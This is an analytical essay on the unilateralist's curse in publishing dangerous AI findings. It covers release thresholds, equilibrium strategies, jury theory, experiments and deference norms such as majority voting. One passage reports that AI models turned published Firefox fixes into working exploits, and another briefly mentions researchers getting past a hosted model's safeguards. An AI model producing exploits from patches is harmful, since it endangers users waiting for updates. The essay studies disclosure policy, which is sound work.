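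Rivalry can also change V* itself. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses a model in which competitors trade safety for speed and an accident would harm all of them. Competitors who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close together and sacrifice safety to win. Openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In less decisive races, openness makes everybody safer. A laboratory deciding whether to announce a test result would need to know how decisive its race is, and its competitors may well disagree about that.

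### A single value of release

An AI finding has no single value, because its holder can release it in different forms. Hagendorff lists eight grades of availability, in ascending order: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. Each step up the scale reduces the skill a stranger needs to use the work.

The steps also help different people. As Shevlane and Dafoe explain, the scientific insight matters most to experts who had almost reached it themselves. Code matters most to people with less skill, because experts could write it from the paper. Trained weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model. The five laboratories may therefore agree that V* is positive for the paper and still disagree about the weights. The formula applies separately to each step, and the number of holders may also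 differ, since many groups can write the paper but only a few can train the model.

Who releases a finding matters because some researchers will take more care than others. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could prepare defensive tools and publish them alongside a finding or in place of its riskier parts. If V* would be +0.5 when a careful laboratory releases the finding this way and −1 when a careless one releases it, the careful laboratory has a reason to go first. This is an exception to the case for restraint, but any laboratory can claim to be the careful one.

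The curse can also affect when a finding is published. A finding that is harmful today may be harmless once defenders have caught up, so laboratories may agree to publish it eventually but disagree about when. If five laboratories independently estimate the earliest safe date, and their estimates are typically off by six months, the earliest estimate will on average be about seven months too soon.

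A deeper difficulty arises when holders disagree about what counts as a benefit. One may care most about preventing a rare catastrophe and another about breaking a company's hold on a technology. Bostrom and colleagues concede that in practice value seldom comes as a single number that people can compare. When two holders agree on every likely consequence and differ only in how much each consequence matters, the one more favourable to disclosure may not have made an error. The group still gets the outcome its most favourable member prefers, which may be unfair to the rest, but the formula can't measure that unfairness as a mistake.

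### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

For many dangerous findings, the sign of V* depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can understand and apply it. A paper that contains everything an attack requires is worse than one that leaves the attacker with years of work.

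The same questions apply to defenders, followed by three more: whether publication will bring more people to work on a solution, whether an effective solution is possible, and how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it. Publication does little for defence if the answer to any of these is unfavourable.

Software flaws usually do well on this test. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and the fix removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Attackers are also quite likely to find the flaw on their own. Nuclear engineering does badly, because knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The master-key weakness was in between, since owners could remove it only by changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

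Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. They mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by voice. That habit is too useful to give up, and no update can fix it. Software that detects AI-generated material offers limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on telephone calls might require somebody to monitor them. Where the defenders are large technology companies with their own AI researchers, they would probably have made the discovery without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

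The framework is deliberately limited to intentional misuse, apart from a brief appendix on accidents, and it excludes the benefits of publication to science, economic growth and public oversight. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still have a positive V*.

Later work has weakened the contrast, mostly by making disclosure in software look riskier. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, but until recently an expert needed days or weeks to work out an attack from it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave 18 published fixes for the Firefox browser to Mythos Preview, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model produced working attacks for eight, the first in just under an hour. Firefox users had typically waited 19 days for these fixes to arrive in a release. The researchers tested only one component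 of the browser, and a real attack involves further steps. Still, Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had also turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

Faster rediscovery means that keeping a software flaw secret protects people for less time, which favours telling the maintainers quickly. Faster attacks, however, make publication more dangerous until everyone has the fix. Neither result makes AI misuse easier to defend against, so Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about AI stand, even though software now compares less favourably with AI than it did.

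Their account of AI needs a qualification, because some AI weaknesses are quite like software flaws. If a researcher finds a way past the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can strengthen the safeguards for every user at once. The lessons of software disclosure therefore apply better to hosted models than to open ones, and better to failed safeguards than to faked voices.

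People still disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. They disagree about how quickly a defence can spread, which is the last of Shevlane and Dafoe's questions. One successful defence by a technology company is not much evidence about how quickly hospitals could adopt one.

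### Where the curse matters most

Armstrong thinks that society often copes with the curse without anyone understanding it. He imagines a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. The researcher is competing with many others and may well be too optimistic, but should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because later stages of drug development are meant to catch such mistakes. Markets similarly rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless, and society gains from the few that succeed even though most fail.

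Armstrong expects this protection to fail in three circumstances. One is tail risk, meaning a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such disasters are too rare for institutions to learn from, and with little data, people rely on theoretical models whose results vary widely. The curse gets worse as estimates vary more. If the harm from releasing research is twice the size of a typical error, at least one of five holders releases it 10.9% of the time. If the typical error doubles and the harm doesn't change, that rises to 57.8%. His example is research that alters flu viruses in ways that could make an escape catastrophic. The scientists involved relied on internal reviews and on colleagues with similar priorities, and they defended their own projects, as competition in research encourages scientists to do.

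The second circumstance is weak regulation. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments could do little to detect or control pollution, so no one checked the inventor's judgement before the product reached the public. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. A product that spreads quickly and becomes popular may be very hard to regulate afterwards.

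In 2016 Armstrong named future AI, though expressly not the AI of the time, as a case of all three together. Some institutions have since appeared, including AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which both tested GLM-5.2. But a model whose weights are already online has no equivalent of the later stages of a drug trial, so testers can warn people about it but cannot recall it. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary White House framework provides for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but so far does not seem to cover open ones. If that is right, the framework leaves developers to judge for themselves whether to make the releases that are hardest to reverse.

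## How a holder can correct their own judgement without consulting anyone

A laboratory that decides alone can still allow for the curse, even if it can't find out who else has the finding or what they think of it. If another holder publishes, the finding will become public anyway, so the laboratory's choice determines the outcome only in the decisive case, in which no other holder publishes. The laboratory should therefore estimate V* given that no other holder publishes, and publish only if the estimate is positive.

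Bostrom and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(V* | decisive) = P(decisive | V*) × P(V*) / P(decisive).

Here P(V*) is how likely each value of V* seems before the holder considers the others, and P(decisive | V*) is the probability that all the others would stay silent if that value were true. Other holders are more likely to stay silent about a harmful finding than a beneficial one, so supposing they are silent lowers the estimate.

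One of the five laboratories estimated the training technique at +0.2, while the other four had estimates below zero. This example assumes that such findings are as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and that their values, like the laboratories' errors, follow the standard bell curve. From its own estimate alone, the laboratory should expect V* to be about +0.1, because half of the estimate's distance from zero is probably error. But if it supposes that four other naive holders have the technique and none of them releases it, each must have an estimate below zero, and the expected V* falls to about −0.75. The laboratory should therefore stay silent, and it can work this out without learning the other estimates.

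The laboratory can make this correction before it knows whether the others will publish. If they stay silent, it should not lower its estimate again, because it already assumed their silence in the calculation. Someone who can block publication alone should instead assume that everyone else wants to publish.

### Bid shading

Rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by the same reasoning, which economists call bid shading. Bostrom and colleagues say that a rational bidder offers only what the item would be worth if the bid won. Winning implies that every rival valued the item less, just as being decisive implies that no other holder judged the finding worth releasing.

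A cautious bidder can bid less and may still win. A holder deciding whether to publish a particular paper has no equivalent of a lower bid, so the same caution means setting a higher threshold for release.

### How high to set the threshold

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a group whose members all use the same one. If every holder releases when their estimate exceeds T, the probability that somebody releases a finding worth V* is 1 − F(T − V*)^N. The best T makes the average of

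V* × [1 − F(T − V*)^N]

as large as possible, where the average runs over all the values that V* might have. At this threshold, a holder whose estimate is exactly T would expect V* to be zero in the decisive case.

With the same bell curves, the threshold is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. The same formula gives the other rows of the table. The last column converts each threshold into how confident a holder must be, based on their own evidence alone, that release would do more good than harm.

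| Holders | Threshold for the estimate | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 79% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 86% |

A threshold of 1 is as large as a typical error. With four holders, someone who is 70% sure that publication would help should still not publish. Their choice matters only if the other three have looked at the same finding and been less convinced that publication would help. In that case 70% is too high, even though it may be right given their own evidence alone.

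If all five laboratories adopt the threshold of 1.13, the chance that at least one of them releases a finding worth −1 falls from 57.8% to about 8%. However, a finding worth +1, which five naive holders would almost certainly publish, now stays private about 5% of the time. This threshold best balances the two errors when harmful and beneficial findings are equally common.

If most findings in a field are beneficial, the threshold should be lower. Suppose findings are worth +1 on average. A lone holder should then publish on any estimate above −1, since a mildly negative estimate is more likely to be wrong than right. With two holders, the threshold rises to about −0.1, so each should be much more cautious than a lone holder but can still publish on a slightly negative estimate. A researcher in a mostly harmless field who used the table's thresholds would suppress useful work.

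### When every holder reasons this way

The calculation is harder if the other holders are making the same correction, because the holder must allow for that when interpreting their silence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, treats this as a problem in game theory and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

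In the post's version, a finding is equally likely to be good or bad to publish, and each holder gets a private signal that is right with a fixed probability. All holders want the same outcome. The main example has 15 holders whose signals are 75% accurate, and each wants the finding published if it is more likely than not to be good. This 50% threshold fits cases where publishing a bad finding is as bad as withholding a good one.

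Suppose that all 15 holders publish whenever their signal is good. One holder's decision then matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which means they all had bad signals. If the holder's own signal is good, it cancels one of the bad signals and leaves 13, each of which triples the odds that publication would do harm. Those odds are then about 1.6 million to one, so the holder should stay silent despite the good signal. "Publish if my signal is good" is therefore not an equilibrium.

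"Never publish" is not an equilibrium in this example either. If all the others have resolved never to publish, a holder learns nothing about their signals from their silence. A holder with a good signal then has only that signal to go on, and should publish because the 75% chance that it is right is above the 50% threshold. "Never publish" can be an equilibrium if holders demand more confidence than a single signal gives them.

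The solution lies between these strategies. Holders with bad signals stay silent, and those with good signals publish with some probability g. If the finding is good, each of the others stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75g. If it is bad, the probability is 1 − 0.25g. A holder will leave the decision to chance only if publishing and staying silent look equally good, which requires the finding to have exactly a 50% chance of being good in the decisive case. In terms of odds,

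3 × [(1 − 0.75g) / (1 − 0.25g)]^14 = 1.

The 3 comes from the holder's own good signal, and the bracket gives the effect of one other holder's silence, repeated 14 times. Solving the equation gives g as about 0.145, so each holder with a good signal publishes roughly 15% of the time.

The holder has to choose by lot whether to publish a dangerous finding because the example allows only two signals, good and bad. Real impressions come in degrees, so a holder can use a stricter threshold instead. Publishing only on the most favourable 15% of their good impressions would have much the same effect on the group.

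The next table compares this strategy with three others.

| Who decides | Bad finding appears | Good finding stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| 15 naive holders | 98.7% | almost never |
| 15 holders who each publish on 15% of good signals | 43% | 18% |
| Majority of the 15 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| One holder alone | 25% | 25% |

The correction more than halves the chance that a bad finding appears, but the group still decides much less accurately than it could by pooling its members' knowledge. If half of all findings are bad, the 15 careful holders choose wrongly about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a single holder following their own signal. The post's title therefore makes the result sound slightly better than it is, though the text describes rational unilateralists as "still rather lousy". A majority vote would do far better, but the holders would have to communicate.

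Errors persist however many holders there are. As the number of holders grows, each becomes less likely to publish, and the chance that a bad finding is published approaches about 42%. The chance that a good finding stays unpublished rises from 6% with two holders to 14% with five, and approaches about 19% in very large groups. If publishing a bad finding is twice as harmful as withholding a good one, holders will want to be two-thirds sure that a finding is good before publishing it. In a very large group, bad findings are then published only 18% of the time, but good ones stay unpublished 54% of the time.

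The post's mathematics comes from a theory of juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one holder can end a secret. A juror's vote matters only if all the others are voting to convict, which suggests that they have seen signs of guilt. A juror with some evidence of innocence may therefore vote to convict as well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that requiring unanimity can make juries likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to nobody publishing a good finding.

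Naive release is sometimes the right choice. In the post's example, three holders have signals that are 60% accurate, and they think publication is worthwhile if there is at least a 10% chance that it is good. If one signal is good and two are bad, that chance is 40%. (The post gives 23%, but its formula yields 40%, and both are above 10%.) A holder with a good signal should therefore publish, even knowing that the other two probably disagree. This might describe a warning about a possible disaster, where a false alarm does little damage.

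### What Armstrong proved about identical agents

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers agents who want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Because they are identical, they all arrive at the same strategy. Armstrong proves that if this strategy is the best one they can share, no agent can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone, so no agent has a reason to break the rule that is best for the group.

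The proof uses symmetry. If all N agents make the same very small change to their strategies, each contributes one Nth of the effect. The shared strategy is already the best, so the combined change can't improve the outcome, and neither can one agent's part of it. A large change by a single agent can't help either, because the expected outcome varies linearly with that agent's probabilities when the others keep theirs fixed.

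So a laboratory that cares only about the common good, accepts the assumptions, and expects the others to use the best shared threshold has no reason to use a different one. The theorem doesn't show that the outcome will be good, however. Publishing on 15% of good signals is the best strategy that the 15 holders can share, and it still lets bad findings out 43% of the time.

Armstrong adds that when the best shared strategy involves chance, one agent can change their own odds without making the expected outcome worse. One of the 15 holders could publish on every good signal while the other 14 still published on 15% of theirs. Bad findings would then appear 55% of the time and good ones would stay unpublished 5% of the time, so the average error would still be about 30%. This is a weakness of the strategy. A holder who departs from the rule alone does no harm on balance and has no particular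 reason to return to it, but if all 15 did the same, bad findings would again appear 98.7% of the time.

He also remarks that the agents could plausibly do better if someone assigned them different roles. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general form of his theorem and explains this possibility with an example of two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If the taxis must follow the same rule, the best they can do is each toss a coin, and half the time they both serve the same group. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing its rule alone, but they do better if one always drives home and the other always drives to work.

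The same is true of the 15 holders. The group's average error would fall slightly if one of them published on every good signal and another never published, but it would rise to about 33% if both published on every good signal. To get the improvement, the two need to know which of them has which role, and a holder working alone can't arrange that.

### What a holder needs to estimate

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out the full correction, because humans only approximate ideal reasoners and have limited ability to calculate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful, partly because of evidence such as *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), in which many subjects voted strategically when a verdict had to be unanimous. But even a perfect reasoner would need information about the other holders that a laboratory may be unable to get.

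To set the right threshold for disclosure, a holder has to estimate how many holders there are. If five laboratories think there are only two of them and use a threshold of 0.54, a finding worth −1 gets out 27% of the time, compared with 8% at the right threshold. If they think there are ten and use 1.51, that finding gets out only 3% of the time, but a finding worth +1 stays private 16% of the time. A rough count is still useful because the threshold rises quickly for the first few holders and slowly after that, so knowing whether there are any other holders matters more than knowing whether there are eight or ten.

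The holder must also judge how accurate the others are, and is easily tempted to overrate its own accuracy by comparison. Suppose a laboratory has a good signal and four naive holders are silent. If all five are 75% accurate, the chance that publication would be good is under 4%. If the laboratory believes that it is 95% accurate and the others only 60%, the chance is 79% and publishing seems justified. The laboratories most in need of correction may well be those most confident in their own evaluations. But if the four silent laboratories all relied on the same misleading benchmark, their silence should count as closer to one opinion than four, and a laboratory with better tests would be right to discount it.

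A holder also has to guess whether the others are making the correction. A naive holder stays silent only when their estimate is below zero, but a holder who uses the threshold of 1.13 also stays silent on estimates between zero and 1.13, so their silence is weaker evidence of harm. A laboratory whose four counterparts all use this threshold should use it too. If all four are naive, it should publish only if its estimate is above about 3.3, which will hardly ever happen.

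### When only some holders adjust

That extra caution has little effect while the others remain naive, because they can still publish. The table shows what happens as more of the five laboratories adopt the threshold of 1.13.

| Laboratories that adjust | Finding worth −1 released | Finding worth +1 released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 50.7% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 99.9% |
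| 3 | 32.7% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 21.3% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 94.9% |

A laboratory's adjustment reduces the risk of a harmful release most when all the others have already adjusted. The first to adjust reduces that risk by about 7 percentage points, and the last reduces it by about 13. Even when four of the five adjust, the remaining naive holder keeps the risk above the 15.9% that a naive holder would pose alone.

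The table shows that each laboratory that adjusts makes harmful release less likely, and that good findings rarely go unpublished while anyone remains naive, so a careful laboratory has reason to adjust even if others don't. It may still find this discouraging, since it gives up credit for discoveries that a less careful rival can publish anyway. Private caution also can't protect the public from holders who have never heard of the curse or who gain too much from publishing to care about it.

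### When silence means ignorance

All these calculations are based on the assumption that the silent parties have the finding and have considered releasing it. *The Unilateralist's Curse: An Explanation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises holders who can't discuss their situation to ask how likely it is that others are in the same position. It suggests that if many are and none has acted, they probably had a good reason. The post also acknowledges that people who haven't acted may not have thought about it much.

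The possibility that the others lack the finding can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example, the laboratory has a good signal that is 75% accurate and four silent counterparts. If all four are certain to have the finding and are naive, the chance that publication would be good is under 4%. If each has only a 50% chance of having it, the figure is 44%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 66%, not far below the 75% that the laboratory would assign on its own evidence. A laboratory that is well ahead of its field can therefore learn very little from others' silence.

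Even laboratories that have the finding may be silent for reasons unrelated to V*, such as keeping a commercial advantage, waiting for a patent, or not having finished the paper. Silence is informative when a laboratory gave up the work as too risky, but outsiders cannot distinguish that laboratory from one that never had the idea.

The age of a finding can help a holder judge whether others have found it and kept quiet. If a method became easy to discover two years ago and many competent groups have worked on the problem since, some of them have probably found it and decided not to disclose it. If the method depends on a model that only one company has, and has had for only a month, nobody else may have had the chance to find it. The holder should then rely mainly on their own evidence.

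## What people did in experiments on unilateral decisions

Experiments suggest that people make only part of this correction. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) report eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental studies with another 847. They define "imposing" an event as making a decision that alone guarantees it will happen. Their opening example is the team that synthesised and published the horsepox genome, which other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse.

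In these studies, everyone who can impose the event has the same goal and differs only in what they know, so if they impose it too often, greed and conflicting values can't be the explanation. Caviola, one of the co-authors, lists what appears to be the same paper under the subtitle *Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning*. The paper came out in the working paper series of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Lewis (2025) still listed it as a working paper in a CV from March of that year, so its results should be read with a little more caution than those of a journal article.

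Some of the experiments were scenario studies, in which participants were given a situation and said what they would do. AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges took part in these. The other experiments were economic games that members of the public played for small sums. Professionals bring relevant experience to a scenario, but they lose nothing by answering badly. Players in a game can lose money, and the experimenter can calculate what they should have done, but the decision is artificial. The eight main experiments averaged about 190 participants each, so the overall pattern is presumably more reliable than the result for any one profession.

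Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative based on their own information, as a naive holder would, even when others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and this responsibility aversion sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that seemed desirable. The naive tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often overall. Responsibility aversion reduced the excess when only a few people could impose the event and they knew that the stakes were high.

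### A game with two boxes

The game in Experiment 5 is simple enough to work through in full. In July 2025, Baldava rebuilt it in *Unilateralist* as a public computer simulation for a course at the Santa Fe Institute.

A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if at least one member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Choosing B corresponds to releasing a finding, and not choosing it corresponds to staying silent. Each member privately receives a signal that points to one of the boxes, along with the percentage chance that the signal is right, which is equally likely to be any number from 51 to 100. The prize is either one cent or one dollar, and every member wants the group to find it.

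Someone playing alone should follow the signal, however weak, and would find the prize 75.5% of the time. In a group of three, a member should choose B only if the signal points to B with a strength of at least 75%. If all three follow this rule, each refrains from choosing B 93.5% of the time when the prize is in A, but only 54.5% of the time when it is in B. A member's choice is decisive only when neither of the others chooses B, and their not choosing it is evidence for A. In that case, B has only a 44% chance of being right if the member has a 70% signal for B, and just over a 50% chance if the signal is 75%.

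In a group of forty, the best threshold is about 96. If the prize is in B, at least one of the other 39 will probably have a nearly certain signal and choose B, so if none of them does, that is strong evidence for A. Someone with an 80% signal should then think there is only about a 15% chance that the prize is in B. The size of the prize doesn't affect the best threshold, because a larger prize increases the loss from both kinds of mistake equally.

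Baldava used the data of Lewis and colleagues to approximate the lowest signal at which people choose B. In his approximation, this threshold averages 75.8 for people playing for a cent in a group of three, which is almost exactly right. In a group of forty, the average rises to only 76.7, about 20 points too low. Playing for a dollar adds 4.4 points in either case. Individual thresholds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 13.5 points.

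The table gives the results that these thresholds would produce. The percentages follow from Baldava's approximations and are not counts of what participants did.

| Group and threshold | Opens B when the prize is in A | Opens A when the prize is in B | Finds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, best threshold | 18% | 16% | 83% |
| 3 members, playing for a cent | 21% | 19% | 80% |
| 3 members, playing for a dollar | 16% | 27% | 79% |
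| 40 members, best threshold | 5% | 4% | 96% |
| 40 members, playing for a cent | 95% | almost never | 53% |
| 40 members, playing for a dollar | 89% | almost never | 56% |

Groups of three do nearly as well as they could, but groups of forty do little better than a coin toss and much worse than any one member would do alone. If all forty members used the best threshold, their signals would let them find the prize 96% of the time.

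Most people would call it prudent to wait for a signal that is 77% reliable, and in a group of three it is. The members of the larger group aren't especially reckless, but they mistakenly keep nearly the same standard when 39 other people can also act. The bidders in Kagel and Levin's larger auctions made a similar mistake.

If laboratories behave like these players, the problem will get worse as more of them rediscover the same technique. A laboratory might set a sensible threshold for release when two competitors have the technique, and see no reason to change it when twenty do. The group could then release almost everything, even though the laboratory has applied its policy consistently.

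### Why fear of responsibility works best in small groups

The same game may explain why responsibility aversion helps when few people can act. Suppose a member playing for a cent chooses B and the box is empty. In a group of three with Baldava's thresholds, there is an 86% chance that nobody else chose B, so this member is probably solely responsible. In a group of forty, the chance is about 6%, because several others have usually made the same mistake. People in a large group therefore have less reason to fear sole responsibility, even though they need to be more cautious.

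Someone who worries about being the only person responsible is right to imagine the case where their choice is decisive. But they are thinking about how they would feel if things went badly, rather than what they could infer about the box from the others' silence. Their fear may make them more cautious without helping them judge how cautious to be.

Group members can easily become too cautious. When three members play for a dollar, their average threshold is about 80, above the best threshold of 75. They open B by mistake less often than they would for a cent, but they miss the prize in B more often and do slightly worse overall. Lewis and colleagues found that responsibility aversion reduces excessive action, but these figures suggest that reducing excessive action doesn't always improve a group's decisions.

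This may be worse in real disclosure decisions, because the public rarely learns who kept quiet. If criminals use a method that a laboratory published, everyone can see where it came from, but if three laboratories each suppress a warning that would have helped defenders, it may be years before anyone finds out. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to stay silent, even when release would do more good than harm.

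Responsibility aversion seems fairly likely to discourage people from disclosing the newest AI methods. Only a few companies may have the method, their staff know a mistake could be serious, and a release carries the company's name. The restraint is likely to weaken as more groups acquire the method, and it may hardly affect someone who can post the details anonymously.

### Juries and oil companies

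Other research suggests that people are better at allowing for the case in which their own choice is decisive. In the jury experiments of Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), people's votes broadly matched the theoretical strategy for verdicts that must be unanimous, but the theory predicted the verdicts of whole groups less accurately.

A group can do badly even when each member comes fairly close to the right strategy, because small errors add up. In the earlier example, each of the 15 holders should publish on about 15% of their good signals, and a bad finding then gets out 43% of the time. If each published on 30% instead, a bad finding would get out 69% of the time, even though the holders would still be ignoring most of their good signals and an observer might well describe them as strategic.

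Hendricks and colleagues (2003) studied the winner's curse in federal auctions and found that firms behaved very rationally. This is more encouraging than the mixed evidence from the Gulf of Mexico leases. It suggests that the failure in the box game isn't inevitable, and that organisations can learn to allow for the likelihood that a winning bidder has overestimated the value.

But oil companies bid repeatedly and can learn from their financial losses, while a laboratory makes far fewer decisions about dangerous findings and seldom gets such clear feedback. AI companies resemble oil companies in expertise and resources, but their opportunities to learn from mistakes are probably closer to those of someone playing the box game for the first time.

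### How a real disclosure decision differs

The experiments leave out much of what a researcher with a dangerous finding would have to consider. Professionals who answered the scenarios gave up nothing by choosing restraint, whereas a researcher who withholds a paper may lose a year's work and the credit for being first. Nobody in the box game gains anything extra by being the one who opens B. Career rewards would probably make unilateral release more common than it is in the experiments, while a company's interest in keeping a profitable method secret would make it less common.

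The stakes in the game were also tiny. People became 4.4 points more cautious when the prize rose from a cent to a dollar, so they might be much more careful about a finding that could kill people. However, that increase was small compared with the correction that a large group needs. If each further hundredfold increase added the same amount, the prize would have to reach several million dollars before the average member of a group of forty was cautious enough. Nobody knows whether the pattern would continue that far, and money is a poor substitute for moral responsibility.

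The game is easier than reality in that each player knows how reliable their signal is, while a laboratory has to judge the quality of its own evidence and may overrate it. A researcher who wrongly felt 97% sure would meet even the strict threshold for a group of forty.

Players also lose the same prize whether they wrongly open box A or box B, so they only need to judge which box is more likely to be right. But someone deciding whether to disclose dangerous research must weigh how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

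Lewis and colleagues did not observe anyone deciding whether to publish a real finding. Such a study would be hard to carry out because researchers can count published papers, but they would also need to know how many people considered publishing the same findings and decided against it, and those people have good reason not to identify themselves. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people pay too little attention to how many others can act than they are evidence of how often an AI laboratory will release something harmful.

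## Deference norms and voting rules for publication

A laboratory that corrects its own judgement still has to guess what others with the same research know. If they can talk to each other, or accept a rule about who decides, they can avoid much of this guessing. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity allows for all three approaches. Under this principle, anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of undertaking or spoiling an action alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse".

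A policy lifts the curse "ex ante" (before anyone knows how the case will turn out) if everyone following it should remove any excess or shortage of releases that the curse would otherwise cause. The principle therefore applies to people who can veto publication as well as to people who can publish. A group can satisfy it and still make many mistakes, as long as its decision rule doesn't bias those mistakes towards release or silence.

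### Deliberating, revising beliefs and deferring

Holders can comply with the principle by deliberating together, sharing their data and reasoning in the hope of resolving their disagreement. The five laboratories with the training technique estimated its value at −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. If they pooled their evidence and acted on the average estimate of −1, they would keep the technique private. If their errors were independent, five laboratories that always did this would release a finding with a true value of −1 only 1.3% of the time.

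But the fifth laboratory may not know who the other holders are, and it can't easily find out without describing the technique. Describing it to a laboratory that hasn't discovered it would create a sixth holder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that telling others may itself be the step in dispute. They add that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a long discussion.

Holders can also revise their beliefs to account for what others think, as they do when they use a stricter threshold. In theory, this could end the disagreement. Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions must reach the same conclusion, but real laboratories rarely start from the same assumptions.

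Finally, a holder can defer in action only. The fifth laboratory still believes that publication would help, but lets someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought" and call it moral deference.

A laboratory can have good reason to obey a decision it believes is wrong. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues compare the case for deference to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's defence of authority. Raz argued that people should normally accept an authority if following it makes them more likely to do what they already have reason to do. The fifth laboratory wants to publish findings that help and withhold findings that harm. If a vote gets this right more often than the laboratory does alone, the laboratory serves its own aim by obeying the vote, even when it can't find the flaw in its own argument.

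### Four deference norms applied to one technique

The simplest deference norm lets one arbitrarily chosen party decide. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a rule that the tallest person able to take the step decides and everyone else abstains. The laboratories could use alphabetical order instead. The technique would stay private if this rule picked any of the four pessimistic laboratories, and would be published if it picked the fifth. This removes the curse because a laboratory's place in the alphabet is unrelated to how favourably it views publication.

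The group is then only as accurate as one laboratory, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people would accept such a rule. The laboratories could do better by choosing the best judge among them, though each might nominate itself. A judge whose typical error was half that of the others would release a finding worth −1 only 2.3% of the time. The rule also requires each laboratory to know who the other holders are, so that it can tell whether it comes first.

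Under another norm, holders defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if universal deference to them would lift the curse. If all five laboratories were in one country where a government office reviews such techniques before publication, they would submit the technique and accept the office's decision. This norm is relatively easy to adopt because people already respect many such institutions. Voluntary customs, such as journals' screening of risky papers, can serve the same purpose as laws.

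The norm works poorly across borders. If the five laboratories are in five countries and each defers to its own government, the most permissive government decides whether the research is released. If each government judges as accurately and independently as a laboratory, the chance of release returns to 57.8%. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that following the norm may mean deferring to a biased procedure.

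The laboratories could instead hold a majority vote, accept the result and encourage others to accept it too. Publication would lose by four votes to one. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, here −0.9, so one extreme estimate can't determine the outcome. If the fifth laboratory's estimate were +20 instead of +0.2, the median would still be −0.9, but the average would rise to about +3. Voting is safer than averaging when one laboratory may be badly wrong or may exaggerate to get its way.

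The last norm is for holders who can't organise a vote. Each holder imagines a vote and publishes only if it thinks most holders would be in favour. If the fifth laboratory correctly guesses that the others are opposed, it doesn't publish.

Guessing correctly is difficult, because a laboratory's main evidence about the others' opinions may be its own opinion. With the bell curves used earlier, an estimate of +0.2 suggests that the true value is about +0.1. The fifth laboratory should then expect each of the others to have a 53% chance of favouring publication, so it would conclude that its imagined vote favours publication. Any positive estimate would lead to the same conclusion, so the laboratory would behave exactly like a naive holder.

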